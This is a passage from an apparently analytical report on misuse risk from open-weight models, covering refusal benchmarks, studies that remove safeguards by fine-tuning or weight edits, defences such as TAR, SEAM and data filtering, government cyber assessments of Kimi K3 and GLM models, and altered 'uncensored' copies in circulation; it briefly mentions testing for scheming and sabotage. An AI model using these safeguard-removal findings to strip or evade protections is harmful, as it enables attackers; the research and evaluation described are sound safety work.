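- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including ones about suicide and eating disorders.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being evaluated.

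Thinking Machines reports the testers' findings in a single summary, which says they found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond existing open models or, where safeguards were the relevant question, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. The safeguard finding matters little for a determined attacker, who would remove the safeguards. Thinking Machines gave the testers early access to Inkling but does not specify whether FAR.AI received the copies with refusals removed. If FAR.AI tested only the released model, the worst-case result has no outside confirmation.

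#### Evidence for the marginal-risk claim

Thinking Machines says it concentrated on marginal risk because neither Inkling model is among the most capable at the frontier. It accepts that this is not sufficient on its own, and it also considered whether image and audio input, easy customisation or wider access could make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use.

Thinking Machines doesn't publish the comparison behind its conclusion, but the general benchmarks in its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) support it indirectly. The card compares Inkling with five other open models on 18 tests of text and image ability. On every test, at least one of those models beat Inkling. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, GLM 5.2 scored 82.7% and Inkling 63.8%. An attacker looking for the strongest open model for computer tasks would probably have chosen a different one.

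General ability only roughly predicts dangerous ability. Two models with similar scores on science questions may know very different amounts about pathogens, especially if only one of the developers filtered its training data. Thinking Machines describes such filtering as a promising but unresolved research question, and the model card mentions safety filtering only in general terms.

The case for Inkling-Small depends more on access. A compressed version runs on one Nvidia B300 processor or two H200s, while the compressed Inkling needs at least four B300s or eight H200s. The smaller model is not consistently weaker. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small scored 80.2% to Inkling's 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and 89.5% to 87.2% on GPQA's science questions.

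Inkling-Small is capable and runs on few processors, so it could widen access to dangerous skills if no comparable model existed. But DeepSeek V4 Flash is about the same size, and the card lists it at 79.0% on the software test and 89.4% on the science questions. This supports the company's claim that Inkling-Small did not meaningfully broaden access, at least for general ability.

Part of OpenAI's case for gpt-oss was that it could not interpret images, but Inkling can. Thinking Machines describes a multimodal test in 17 languages that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar. The test measures whether the model can recognise a harmful request, but not whether it could help someone understand a photograph of a failed experiment. The tests of weapons knowledge may have included such images, but the company does not say so.

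Thinking Machines also states its conclusion more firmly in the model card than in the post. In the post, it says that releasing Inkling was "not likely" to add material risk. In the model card, it says that Inkling "did not present risk of material uplift" beyond what was already available. The post's wording better suits the experiment, which did not include capability training and whose scores are not public.

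Thinking Machines expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping a release. It also proposes releasing models in stages. For example, a developer could offer fine-tuning on its own computers before publishing the weights, and observe how customers' training changes the model while it can still cut off access. That would complement a worst-case test, which covers only the training methods and data that the testers think to try.

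### Refusal scores for other 2026 models

The two Inkling model cards also list refusal scores for other developers' open models. FORTRESS has adversarial prompts, on which a higher score means safer answers, and benign prompts, on which a higher score means fewer unnecessary refusals. StrongREJECT tests whether models resist known jailbreaks.

| Model | FORTRESS, adversarial | FORTRESS, benign | StrongREJECT |
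|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 77.3% | 95.4% | 99.4% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 64.8% | 94.6% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.0% | 99.2% | 97.4% |

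These scores come from a competitor's documents and cover the models as released. They don't show whether DeepSeek, Nvidia or the other developers fine-tuned their own models in safety tests before release.

The scores also show that as-released results can depend heavily on the test. All ten models' StrongREJECT scores are within 2.4 percentage points of each other, while their adversarial FORTRESS scores range from 32.0% to 86.3%. A developer who reported only StrongREJECT could describe the DeepSeek models as about as safe as the others.

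These differences might matter to someone who cannot fine-tune a model, because they affect which models will help without much persuasion. The two DeepSeek models are capable and comparatively permissive on FORTRESS. Because they are available, removing Inkling's refusals is less likely to give an attacker something new. For the same reason, a developer can't establish low misuse risk by showing that its own model refuses more often, since an attacker can choose a different model.

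## Independent experiments on the skill and cost of altering open models

Meta assumed that the people who might misuse its model were not experts in language models, while OpenAI assumed a skilled team with a seven-figure computing budget. Outside researchers have found that removing an open model's refusals takes far less than the team and budget OpenAI assumed. An attacker with a small budget can also raise a model's score on simple hacking puzzles. Restoring knowledge that a developer kept out of the training data looks harder, but the main experiment on this used fairly small models and a cheap attack.

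### Removing refusals

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried to undo the safeguards of 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion weights. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were copies of one Llama model that other researchers had modified to resist tampering. They used nine kinds of attack. Six trained the model on harmful material, two trained it on harmless material to see whether its safeguards would fail by accident, and one interfered with its internal calculations as it ran. For each attack on each model, the researchers' software tried 40 variants and kept the most harmful result.

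Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This rule excluded models that the attack had badly damaged. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the test, down from 59%.

They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's grader, which scores answers on whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. These models also averaged at least 0.82 across the malicious attacks, so an attacker would not have to search long for an attack that worked. Training on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, but by less.

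These scores are better evidence that a model will answer than that it can answer correctly, because a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. After the attacks, the Llama models with chat training scored slightly higher than the versions without it. They refused about as often but wrote better answers.

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (2026), which announced the study, calls the 21 models leading. They are popular but small by current standards, and gpt-oss-120b has almost 15 times as many weights as the largest of them. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few preliminary tests on bigger models, which were no more resistant to the same attack than smaller models from the same families. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93 and its 8-billion-weight counterpart 0.83, while Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3-8B 0.81.

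#### The effect of size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied model size more systematically, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. To estimate how dangerous a model is in practice, they multiplied the share of dangerous requests it answers by its accuracy on harmless questions about related science. A model that answers 5% of dangerous requests and gets 85% of the science questions right would score 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04. If an attacker got it to answer 95% of dangerous requests, the score would be about 0.81. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the safety gap.

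In biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose with model size from about 55% to about 85%. The gap in scores between the original and altered versions therefore widened as the models got larger. Most of the original versions scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so testing only those would not have shown that the larger models were more dangerous in an attacker's hands.

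The estimate assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method overstates the risk if the model is less accurate on dangerous questions.

#### Hardware, skill and damage

Dombrowski and colleagues worked on a single machine with eight H100 processors. They say this is enough to remove the safeguards from models with up to about 300 billion weights, well above the size of gpt-oss-120b. They had to use a compressed version of the 405-billion-weight Llama. They do not give a cost or say how long the work took. Renting such a machine would cost $14 to $28 an hour at the 2025 and 2026 prices quoted earlier, which range from $1.70 to $3.53 per processor-hour.

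Altering a model also takes little data. One of the study's methods trained the model on about 50 examples, and another edited the weights without any training. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with less damage to larger models. The weight edit was cheaper and left quality about the same.

Neither study measured how much skill an attacker needs, since experienced researchers did all the work. But both teams have published software that automates most of the process, which further weakens Meta's reason for leaving out fine-tuning.

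### Adding capability

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets access to what the model already knows. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined how much an attacker with a small budget could also improve a model's hacking ability. They allowed eight hours of H100 GPU time, which they priced at less than $36. Their hypothetical attacker had no expert advice or stronger model to learn from, only the model itself and a signal showing whether each attempt had succeeded.

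The researchers tested a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights on 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. With one attempt per puzzle, the model solved 58% on average. Using the budget raised the score to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The largest improvement came from letting the model learn from its failed attempts at a puzzle, without changing its weights.

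Part of this gain comes from retrying, because the 58% is for one attempt, while the improved score counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Retrying works best when an attacker can copy the target and test it in private. Against a live system, the attacker has to improve the model beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found tended to take more computing power.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on only 33 of its own successful attempts, and it then did better on puzzles it had not seen. More training on the same attempts made its answers less varied, so it gained less from retrying.

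OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss, but that result may be compatible with this finding because the conditions differed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and its test challenges were much harder. It also allowed 12 attempts both before and after the hacking training, so retrying could not account for any difference between the two scores.

Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and the steps per attempt until the score stops rising. OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts with gpt-oss, but the 367-attempt estimate by Wallace and colleagues suggests that the score was still rising at that point.

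These results do not carry over easily to biology. This kind of self-improvement works well for hacking because an attacker usually learns immediately whether an attempt has worked. A laboratory procedure may take days to fail, and someone has to carry it out. To improve a model at biology or chemistry, an attacker will usually need good training material from elsewhere.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an open model on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry, and that outputs from more capable models produced larger gains. The most an attacker can get out of an open model may therefore rise after its release, even if the released weights and the training methods stay the same. OpenAI's experiment included some help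 of this kind from o3 and a precursor of o3, but attackers in late 2026 may be able to use considerably stronger models.

A general search found no later fine-tune of gpt-oss that beat OpenAI's worst-case scores. This is weak evidence that none exists, because someone who made one might keep it private or never run the same tests.

### Defences that developers add after training

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. One method, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that its refusals survive them. Another, SEAM, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability, which would make the model useless to the attacker.

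In the TamperBench study, TAR reduced the worst-case harmfulness of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But it also made the model much less useful, even before any attack. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from about 45% to about 18%, and only eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would accept that loss for so small a gain in safety.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four barely changed the average harmfulness of the two chat-trained models across the full set of attacks. Two others badly damaged the Llama models without making them safe. The researchers then tuned two defences against a weaker attack that used little training and very little harmful data. One of them cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength version, neither defence kept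 any of the three models' harmfulness below 0.82.

This dependence on the strength of the attack helps explain why defences often look better in the papers that introduce them. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that such papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small updates to the weights). When other researchers attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. In a February 2026 abstract for the TamperBench project, Hossain and colleagues named one defence, Triplet, as a leading method, but the later version omits this and concludes that current defences largely fail.

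Attackers may not need fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested the defenses TAR and SEAM against two simple attacks that involve no training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model defended with SEAM complied with at most 2% of the harmful requests in each of three test sets before the attacks, and with between 73% and 96% afterward.

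TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much. Kuo and colleagues report the protected model's compliance on one test set under the same attack as 33% in one table and 77% in another. They also counted the attack as successful on a request if any of its many variants worked, so their main figures overstate how often a single altered copy would comply. When they limited the attacker to far fewer variants, the attacks still kept most of their effect.

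*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that testing a defence only against fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate it in ways that take fewer resources. These methods don't necessarily make the resulting model more dangerous. OpenAI had already reduced gpt-oss's refusals to almost zero in its experiment, so a less resource-intensive way to do this would not change its worst-case estimate, but it would allow more people to remove the model's refusals.

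### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

TAR and SEAM are designed to keep an attacker from using knowledge the model still has. Filtering the pretraining data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, is meant to keep the model from learning that knowledge. An attacker then has to find suitable documents, which may take expert help, and train the model on them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The models had the same design, but some were trained on all the available text and others on filtered text. Both filters first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords. The stricter filter discarded all the flagged documents, while the other used a small language model to check some of them and kept those that looked harmless. Filtering took less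 than 1% of the computing used for training.

The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, many of them probably harmless. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they did no better than chance on the hardest form of the biology test.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of four-choice biology questions, when random guessing would score 25%. They therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Dombrowski and colleagues used the standard version in their study of the safety gap, so the smallest Llama model's 55% may reflect good guessing more than knowledge of biology.

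#### The cost of undoing a filter

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related scientific text to try to restore the missing knowledge. The filtering resisted this throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best post-training defences.

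The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Even at $5 per processor-hour, that would cost about $170. The text used in the attack amounted to less than 0.1% of the models' original training data. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the attack is not large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for little extra money.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made collection of about 24,000 documents. That collection and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to build, over a thousand times the estimated cost of the computing. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and get substantial help from experts. The collection is also a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, which might be harder to obtain. But they note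 that their estimate is quite uncertain, because it is poorly understood how the effort spent on such data relates to the damage it does.

An attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford those costs. Filtering may do more to stop people with a few hundred dollars than to stop the attacker OpenAI assumed.

#### Ways around a filter

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer. Adding a post-training defence prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

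O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. Someone who can't understand the passage without help might still need it. Because gpt-oss can search the web and read what it finds, filtering its training data offers less protection against information that is easy to find online.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. A model may need thousands of specific documents to learn virology, but it can learn to comply with harmful requests in many ways. Cybersecurity poses a further problem because the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. Casper and colleagues describe filtering for such subjects as an open question.

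#### Later work on filtering

Experiments on smaller models also support filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removed as much unwanted knowledge with less damage to the rest. Their filtering became more effective as model size increased, and it withstood fine-tuning attacks. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), so the trend may not continue up to the size of gpt-oss. *DETER* (2026) investigates whether developers could use the excluded documents to train a model so that the subject is harder to learn later.

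*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the usual explanation of the Deep Ignorance result. Two models can give identical answers and still differ in how quickly fine-tuning changes them, because the speed also depends on how their weights are scaled. The paper describes an adjustment that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged. After this adjustment, the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model learned the harmful subject more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the documents, including those the filter removed.

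Filtering still has some value, since the filtered models did start with less knowledge. But some of their resistance to fine-tuning may have been unrelated to the missing documents, and a skilled attacker might be able to remove that part with little effort. The original 10,000-step result is therefore a less reliable estimate of the effort an attack requires than it first appeared.

#### Why filtering seemed to do less for gpt-oss

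Casper and colleagues contrast Deep Ignorance with gpt-oss, for which filtering appeared to be ineffective. They suggest that filtering works better when a developer removes a whole field of science rather than a narrow topic, and that the details of the filter matter. Developers rarely publish enough about their filters for outsiders to compare them.

The two experiments also tested the removal of different amounts of data. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini concerned the effect of halving several biology datasets, and a model can learn a lot from the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their subject, and chose to lose harmless documents rather than miss dangerous ones. A developer who wanted similar protection for a larger model would probably have to accept similar losses, and might end up with a model less useful to biologists.

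### What different attackers can achieve

The computing in these experiments cost very little compared with the budget that OpenAI assumed:

| Aim | Largest model | Computing | Approximate cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals (Dombrowski and colleagues) | 405 billion weights, compressed | Eight H100s, time not given | $14 to $28 an hour | Compliance rose from under 5% to as much as 95% |
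| Improve hacking (Wei and colleagues) | 32 billion weights | Eight H100-hours | Under $36 | Score on easy puzzles rose by over 40% |
| Restore filtered biology knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion weights | 34 H200-hours | $170 at $5 an hour | Filtered models resisted |

A person with little technical skill can get a model that no longer refuses harmful requests, usually by downloading one. This gives them access to whatever biology the model learned in its original training. None of these studies tested whether such a person could do anything dangerous with the answers.

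Someone who knows how to fine-tune models can remove a model's refusals for a small sum, even if its developer has specially protected it. They can also make the model better at easy hacking puzzles, mostly by using it more cleverly. There is less evidence that they could make it much better at difficult hacking, or teach it a dangerous science that its developer had thoroughly filtered out of its training data.

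There is little independent evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do. At the June 2025 price of $2.36 per H100-hour, $1 million would buy more than 12,000 times as many processor-hours as the attack on the Deep Ignorance models used, and none of the outside experiments came near that scale. These experiments support OpenAI's assumption that attackers can remove refusals, and suggest that attackers with far less money can too. But the claim that a rich and skilled team could add only a little to gpt-oss's dangerous abilities still depends on OpenAI's own experiment.

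## Evidence from open models after release

Tests of published models in 2026 found that their safeguards did little to prevent misuse, and that the best open models were quickly getting better at hacking. Copies with refusals removed are easy to find, including one of gpt-oss-20b. But none of the reported cases of misuse shows whether OpenAI's worst-case estimate for gpt-oss was right.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

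The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the weights were available, and updated it on 12 August. They ran only some tests because of K3's hosting setup.

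One was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark with 41 tasks, each based on a recent vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn the vulnerability into a working attack and gets credit for milestones along the way. An early milestone is crashing the program. The most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32% and did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any task. The top US models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

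The other was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the agencies estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
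| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, in 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 raised the level of cyber capability available in open-weight models. The most cyber-capable one in June 2026 had been GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the one complete attack that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and an attack path that its designers had deliberately built in.

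One success in ten attempts is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed would have about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 attempts, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

A year earlier, o3 and every version of gpt-oss had failed on all five of OpenAI's emulated networks without hints. Those networks were different, so the comparison is only a rough measure of progress, but it suggests that OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss would be a poor guide to the open models of 2026.

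### K3 with its safeguards, US models without

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 with its safeguards in place. For the closed US models, they disabled system-level safeguards, such as filters, to reduce refusals and measure the models' full ability. The public versions of those models include these safeguards.

This difference could make K3 look less capable than it is, if K3 refused some tasks or performed below its ability on them. The effect was probably small, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Most of the gap between K3 and the US models therefore seems to reflect a difference in ability.

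For someone planning an attack, though, the gap is likely to be smaller than the difference in scores. An attacker can use all the ability K3 showed in the tests, but has to get past a closed model's safeguards before using that model for the same purpose. If those safeguards work well, the weaker open model could be more useful.

The agencies also did not train K3 to be better at hacking, which anyone with enough computing power can try now that the weights are public. Their scores show the hacking ability an attacker would start with, and their tests are much closer to Meta's tests of Code World Model as released than to OpenAI's tests with malicious fine-tuning.

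### How quickly open models improved

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Safeguards hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns against using hacking tests to draw conclusions about other dangerous abilities. The results are therefore of limited use in the debate about gpt-oss, which has mostly concerned biology.

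Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At GLM-5.2's price, 22 attempts would cost about $1,000, which an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the target could easily afford.

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further on one kind of task. Researchers at Anthropic gave it known browser vulnerabilities, and it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference could be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier and restricted access to it because of its hacking ability.

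In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison. But CAISI, which has no such interest, had also singled out GLM-5.3 for its hacking ability in an assessment of 17 September.

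According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, nevertheless reports that the model matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open model had reached that level before, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. The result does not show how much ability Moonshot removed or how easily an attacker could train it back in.

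*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) and *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) report tests for the research organisation FAR.AI in which the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro were easy to bypass. The refusal rates of the released models were therefore little guide to how the models would respond to a misuser.

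### Altered copies in circulation

People who want a model that doesn't refuse can also download one that somebody else has altered. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) describe a series of models they altered to remove refusals and published on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The series includes a version of gpt-oss-20b that refused 2% of 100 harmful prompts, compared with 99% for the original. Zhao and Dong call their method relatively simple and report only minor losses in general ability.

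OpenAI never made a worst-case version of gpt-oss-20b, and Jinx provides a small part of the missing evidence. It confirms that outsiders could remove the smaller model's refusals without ruining it. But Zhao and Dong tested reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, not biology or hacking, and they did not train the model to be better at anything dangerous. Their results therefore don't show how close gpt-oss-20b could come to OpenAI's High threshold.

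The series also includes DeepSeek R1-0528 and a large Qwen3 Thinking model. OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with models from both families, which it jailbroke to make them answer. An attacker no longer needs a working jailbreak, which supports OpenAI's decision to count what those models could do when they did not refuse.

Zhao and Dong justify publishing the altered models partly by citing OpenAI's gpt-oss release as evidence that current open-weight models are not capable enough to pose significant risks. They describe Jinx as a "laboratory toy". OpenAI's tests offer some support for the claim of low risk for gpt-oss-20b, which is weaker than the model OpenAI altered, but less for the other models in the series, which OpenAI neither fine-tuned nor cleared for release. A developer's risk claim can evidently influence what others feel free to publish, including models the developer never meant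 it to cover.

Jinx is one of many such projects. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Abliteration means editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. By November, the site also hosted altered copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1, so people had altered some of the most capable open models within months of their release.

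Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to generate malicious code. In early October it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly advertised for offensive hacking, but other models with similar descriptions stayed up. Stokel-Walker quotes Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular tool for removing refusals, as saying that the tool only "turns a model into an answering machine". Such a model can have harmless uses, such as discussing malware with a security researcher.

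The figure of 6,500 is the number of models, not the number of people using them. Many could be near-duplicates, or small models of little use to an attacker. Download counts would not show the number of users either, because one person can download a model repeatedly and a single download can serve thousands of people. There is no sound public estimate of how many people run altered models, or how many do so to cause harm.

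The creators' descriptions are also unreliable evidence of ability, because sellers and hobbyists have good reason to exaggerate. One group, for example, claims that its version of GLM-5.3 has written working ransomware. Stokel-Walker reports a more useful result from Anthropic, whose researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Anthropic's work was roughly the first stage of OpenAI's procedure, but done by a competitor after the release.

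### Reported misuse

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks by July 2026 in which AI served as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 different AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These totals do not show how many of the tools were open models. They also do not establish that the plots depended on AI, because the attackers might have managed with a search engine.

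OpenAI's High threshold concerns attacks on a far larger scale. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) treat the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as still to come. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how it might happen.

Criminals buy access to AI models that don't refuse. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service called Luciferus for sale on a hacking forum and said it could generate malware. Not every such service is a misuse of an open model. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, describes a similar service, Kriminal, that turned out to be reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model.

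Another prominent case also involved a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to the September 2026 revelation that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. If they had run an open model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen the conversations. Counts of known cases therefore tend to overstate how much closed models are misused relative to open ones.

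In early October, there was still little public evidence about GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, which implied that obvious damage would come quickly. But a month is a short time to plan an attack, discover it, investigate it and identify the model used.

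### Whether any case tests the gpt-oss estimate

A case could test OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss-120b only if it involved a version of the model with training comparable to OpenAI's. Investigators would also have to recover the model or records of its use, and work out how much it had helped compared with other tools. None of the cases above meets these conditions, because most involve other models and the rest do not identify the model.

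A failed attack would not confirm the estimate either. Someone who tried to make a pathogen with gpt-oss might fail because the model gave bad advice, or because they couldn't buy the right equipment. A successful attack by a novice who relied heavily on an altered gpt-oss would be much stronger evidence, since it would suggest that OpenAI had underestimated the model's capability.

If no serious biological attack has been traced to an open model a year after its release, that is only weak evidence that the model is safe. Such attacks are rare whatever tools people have, so a year without one is likely even if the model is dangerous. The evidence is weaker still because people can use the model privately, so some attacks would never be traced to it.

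A year without publicly reported misuse can be weak evidence about a model's risk. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would in hindsight count as High at about 25%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious biological misuse case in a given year is 5% if the model is High and 1% if it is not, and that investigators publicly link one case in five to the model. The chance of a year with no publicly linked case is then 99% if the model is High and 99.8% if it is not. After such a year, Greenblatt's 25% should fall only to about 24.8%.

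A lack of reported cases would be stronger evidence if misuse were common and easy to detect. If a serious case were 50% likely with a High model and 5% likely otherwise, and every case became public, a year without one would lower the same estimate to about 15%. Hacking fits these conditions better than biology does, because attempts are frequent and victims often find traces of them. But those traces rarely show which model the attacker used, and by mid-2026 a capable attacker had little reason to choose gpt-oss over newer open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

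## What a worst-case test can and cannot prove

No reported case of misuse has tested OpenAI's estimate for gpt-oss, so the argument for releasing the model still relies on inferring risk from its test scores. To conclude from those scores that risk is low, a developer has to assume that attackers can't do much better than its own testers and that the tests reflect real danger. For a claim about marginal risk, it also has to assume that it measured existing models fairly. A more thorough fine-tuning run mainly helps support the first assumption.

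### How much the testers may have missed

A test score shows that a model can do at least that well. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores M, the highest score anyone could get from it is C, and T is the level at which it becomes dangerous. The developer knows M but not C. Finding that M is below T does not establish that C is below T. For that, the developer also needs

C − M < T − M.

The left side is the elicitation gap, or how much the testers missed. The right side is the safety margin.

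For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, the test on errors in published laboratory protocols, after OpenAI's biology training. If the median expert's score of 42% stands in for T, which OpenAI has not published, the margin is 13.8 points. Adding the biology data had raised the score by 2.6 points, so an attacker would need a further gain more than five times as large to reach T. If T were 30%, the margin would be less than two points, and a slightly better training run could overturn the conclusion.

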